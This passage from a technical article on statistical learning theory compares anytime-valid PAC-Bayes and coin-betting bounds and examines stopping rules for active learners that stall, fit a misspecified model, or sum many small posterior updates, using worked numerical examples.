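*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (2023) avoids this loss. It considers a gambler who bets on whether a model will err on the next example, at odds that are fair for the model's true error rate L. The gambler's wealth is a supermartingale. If the gambler knew the final training error L̂ in advance, the best constant betting strategy would turn one unit into exp(n·kl(L̂‖L)). Without that knowledge, the gambler can still get at least this amount divided by √(π(n+1)). By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1−δ, the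 wealth never reaches 1/δ, so n·kl(L̂‖L) never exceeds ln(√(π(n+1))/δ). The change of measure extends this bound from one model to every posterior. The table compares the methods on the running classifier and on a case like Li and Long's, with 659 examples, an error of 0.039 on them, and a divergence of ln 4.

| Bound | Valid for | Running classifier | 659 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kl form | one n, fixed in advance | 0.107 | 0.078 |
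| Union bound with δ/(n(n+1)) | every n | 0.110 | 0.109 |
| Joined ranges | every n | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| Coin betting | every n | 0.107 | 0.077 |

Chugg and colleagues call union bounds over all sample sizes too loose, while Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues reply that supermartingales remove only a logarithmic term. That term is negligible compared with 200 nats of divergence, but it accounts for most of the gap between 0.077 and 0.109 in the smaller problem. The coin-betting bound makes it unnecessary to choose between the two methods when the examples are independent and the losses lie between 0 and 1.

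### Examples that the learner chose

A bound that holds at any stopping time can still apply to the wrong population if the learner chose its own examples. The supermartingale version of Catoni's bound does not require independence, because each factor only has to average at most 1 given the earlier examples. But Chugg and colleagues make clear that, without independence, it bounds the average of the losses expected at each step given the earlier examples. This average is the expected risk for a random sample, but for an active learner it is the expected loss on the kinds of input the learner chose to query.

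One remedy is to reweight the examples. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) estimates how much more common each input is in the target population than in the training data, and weights its loss accordingly. The resulting bound holds at any stopping time, but it must also allow for errors in the estimated weights.

*Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* (Rodemann and Bailie, 2025) makes no assumption about the distribution of the chosen examples. Its results cover any learner that alternates between fitting a model and changing its own training sample, including active learning and self-training, in which the model labels extra examples itself. The first n examples must be a random sample, and the algorithm must meet two conditions that its user can check. First, the loss must change by at most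 L_ℓ times the distance that an example moves. Second, if two training samples are close together, the next round of selection must leave them at most L_s times as far apart.

They measure the distance between two samples, or between a sample and the population, by the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that the examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. With high probability, the initial sample is within some distance β₀ of the population. The second condition implies that T rounds of selection move the sample at most a further distance β_T. The first condition converts the total distance into a limit on the loss:

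expected risk ≤ average loss on the altered sample + L_ℓ·(β₀ + β_T).

The only random event in the proof concerns the initial sample, so the bound holds for all values of T at once without splitting δ among them.

In one example, a model uses the age and operating pressure of pipelines to predict which will fail. It starts with 10,000 labelled pipelines and labels one more itself in each round. After 100 rounds, with 95% confidence, its expected log loss is at most 0.179 above its loss on the altered sample. To keep this bound below 0.2, the model must stop after 239 rounds.

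These figures are loose. The initial sample accounts for 0.163 of the 0.179, and that part shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many labels. The restrictions on the model's weights keep its log loss between 0.37 and 1.17, and a gap of 0.179 is more than a fifth of that range. For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of about 0.01 on the gap. The underlying theorem also contains two constants, which Rodemann and Bailie set to 8 and 1/12.

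The stopping rule also serves a different purpose from the rules based on the posterior's movement. The limit on the gap grows with every round, even if all the new labels are correct, so stopping at 239 rounds limits the harm that the chosen examples could do. It doesn't show that the model has finished learning. The condition on the selection rule also excludes some common methods, such as always querying the single most uncertain input, because a tiny change in the model can switch the query to a distant input.

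Another of their bounds drops this condition and leads to a check. The learner keeps its initial random sample and computes the current model's loss on it after each round. The bound on excess risk rises by the difference between this loss and the first model's loss on the same sample. The first model minimised that loss, so the difference is never negative. The bound can therefore reveal harm from the chosen examples, but not benefit.

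### Learners that stall

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common inputs, each labelled by a fair coin flip. The prior gives equal weight to every possible labelling, so the model is well-specified. The learner queries only 100 of the inputs, perhaps because someone filtered the list. The first query of each input moves the posterior by ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Once the learner has seen all 100, the posterior gives probability 1 to the label that any further query returns, so the one-step KL is exactly 0. But the learner still has to guess on the other 900 inputs, so its overall error rate is 45%.

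A rule that tracks only the posterior's movement would stop here. An anytime-valid certificate does not reveal the problem either. If the learner draws 10,000 queries at random from its 100 inputs, the training error is 0 and the posterior's divergence from the prior is 69.3 nats. The union-bound version of the kl form then gives an upper bound of 0.0096 on the error. This bound is correct for the 100 inputs, but it does not cover the other 900.

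The learner can detect the stall using only unlabelled inputs. It can compute the expected one-step KL without the label, and for an input drawn at random from all 1,000, this is 0.9 × 0.693 = 0.624 nats. If the learner had queried random inputs from the start, its updates would have shown that it had more to learn. After it had seen 100 different inputs, nine out of ten queries would still have moved the posterior by 0.693 nats.

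Labeling 20 inputs drawn at random from the full list would also reveal the problem. The learner would make nine errors on average, and the probability that it would make none is less than 1 in 100,000.

### Models that settle on a poor fit

Checking random unlabelled inputs detects the stalled learner, because its posterior is still spread evenly over the labels it has not seen, but does not detect a misspecified model whose posterior has narrowed. In the Gaussian example, where the noise has variance 4 but the model assumes 1, the average one-step KL falls from 0.020 nats at n = 100 to 0.0002 at n = 10,000, while the posterior predictive's log loss stays about 0.81 nats above that of the true distribution. The one-step KL goes to zero even when all the models in the updated posterior fit badly, because it compares the forecast only with those models.

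Letting the learner choose its examples can make this worse. Suppose the true value at an input x between −1 and 1 is x², and the model fits straight lines with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. A learner that always queries the input with the largest predictive variance will query only −1 and 1, where the true value is 1. The fitted line approaches the constant 1, and the labels agree with it apart from the noise. At n = 100, the expected one-step KL is 0.010 at the queried inputs and 0.007 on average over random inputs, so checking either figure would not reveal the poor fit. If the inputs in use are spread evenly, the mean squared error, excluding noise, is 0.533, compared with 0.089 for the best straight line, the constant 1/3.

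Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split such an error into three parts. The first is the error of the best predictor in the model class, which is 0.089 here, and no amount of data removes it. The second is the squared distance between the fitted predictor and the best one, which is 0.444. The third depends on whether the fitted predictor deviates from the best one in the same direction as the best one deviates from the truth. It is zero for unrestricted straight lines but can be nonzero for other models. If the model allowed only constants of at least 0.5, the best one would be 0.5, and the three parts of the error for the same fitted constant of 1 would be 0.117, 0.250 and 0.167. The learner's choice of inputs then pushes the fit further in the direction in which the model is already wrong, which Tang and colleagues call amplification.

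They list several causes of misspecification, including omitted variables and mistaken beliefs about the noise, which Grünwald and Van Ommen studied in 2017. Their upper bound on the error includes a misspecification term that does not shrink with more data. The bound multiplies this term by the largest ratio, over all inputs, of how common an input is in use to how common it is in training. It requires every input to have some chance of selection, so it gives no limit for the learner that never queries 900 of its 1,000 inputs. If that learner used a tenth of its labels on inputs drawn at random from the full list, the ratio would be at most 10.

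Tang and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing inputs based on how informative they are, how closely they resemble the target population, and how well their errors offset the model's bias. In their experiments, this rule led to better predictions than rules based on information alone, resemblance alone, or the two combined.

Agreement among a model's own samples is not evidence against misspecification. Li and Long studied systems that ask a language model the same question several times and return the most common answer. As the number of samples grows, the output settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. On a set of 500 harder maths problems, both models they tested gave a wrong answer more often than the correct one on more than a quarter of the questions.

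Labelled random inputs can reveal a poor fit. If the model is correct, the posterior predictive's average log loss on them should be close to its predicted loss. In the Gaussian example with the wrong noise variance, the predicted loss at n = 100 is 1.42 nats and the actual average is 2.92 nats. With 20 random observations, this gap is more than nine times the standard error that the model implies. In the straight-line example, the true value lies more than three noise standard deviations from the prediction on 84% of inputs, so a few random labels would be enough to reveal the poor fit.

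The same random labels can also certify an error rate, as in any held-out test. If the predictor makes no errors on 59 labels, its error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. If the learner reuses the labels after each of 50 rounds and stops when the predictor makes no errors on them, the problem of repeated looks arises again. With a union bound over the 50 rounds, the learner needs 135 labels for the same guarantee.

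### Small steps that add up

Even with random inputs, a small limit on the next change in risk does not limit how much the learner could still improve. In a model with one parameter, the average one-step KL is about 1/(2n). For a loss between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality then limits the change from one more example to about 1/(2√n). These limits shrink as n grows, but their sum over the next k examples is about √(n+k) − √n, which grows without bound. At n = 100, each example can change the risk by at most about 0.05, yet the limits for the next 21 examples add up to about 1, the whole range of the loss. At n = 10,000, each limit is about 0.005, and the sum reaches 1 after about 200 examples.

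Comparing two distant posteriors directly gives a tighter limit than adding up the one-step limits. In the Gaussian example, the divergence between the posteriors at n = 100 and n = 200 averages 0.344 nats, so Pinsker's inequality limits the change to 0.41, while the one-step limits add up to 4.1. But doubling the data moves the posterior by about 0.35 nats at any sample size, so the direct limit does not shrink as n grows either.

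The actual improvements are smaller than these limits, but they also add up. In the Gaussian example at n = 100, all later observations together lower the randomised predictor's risk about a hundred times as much as the next one does. The ratio is 1,000 for the learner with 1,000 inputs if it has seen 100 of them and queries at random. Its next label lowers the error rate by 0.00045 on average, but the rate eventually falls from 0.45 to zero.

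The same objection applies to ordinary optimization. *A general recipe for data-adaptive anytime-valid envelopes for iterative algorithms* (2026) calls it ad hoc to stop when successive parameter values barely differ. It notes that the usual performance measure gives no valid confidence set around the optimum at the stopping point. The paper proposes an upper limit on the remaining error that holds at every step and adapts to the data, because worst-case limits are usually too large to be useful.

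A well-specified Bayesian learner can decide when to stop better from the expected one-step KL than from the next label's effect on the error rate. Averaged over truths drawn from the prior, the expected one-step KL equals the posterior predictive's entire remaining excess log loss. With 1,000 inputs and random queries, the next label barely lowers the error rate, but the expected one-step KL is still 0.624 nats, so a rule based on it would continue.

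If the model is well-specified, Xu and Raginsky's bound limits the remaining excess error rate to √(KL/2), so further data could lower the error rate of the best predictions the posterior allows by at most that much. Without assumptions about the model, Pinsker's inequality gives the same limit, but only on how much one more example changes the randomised predictor's error rate. At an expected KL of 0.0049, the limit is about 0.05.

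The inference requires the expected KL(new‖old), averaged over possible outcomes and over inputs drawn at random from the target population. The KL from a single observation varies too much to replace this average. The inference also requires an exact or closely approximated posterior, and a true parameter that is not far outside the prior's plausible range.

If these conditions hold, the learner can set a stopping threshold based on how much more data could still reduce the loss. In the Gaussian example, the expected one-step KL falls below 0.01 nats after 49 observations, and from then on more data can lower the average log loss by at most 0.01 nats. For a classifier with one well-determined parameter, guaranteeing that more data can lower the error by at most one percentage point requires an expected KL of 0.0002, which takes about 2,500 examples.
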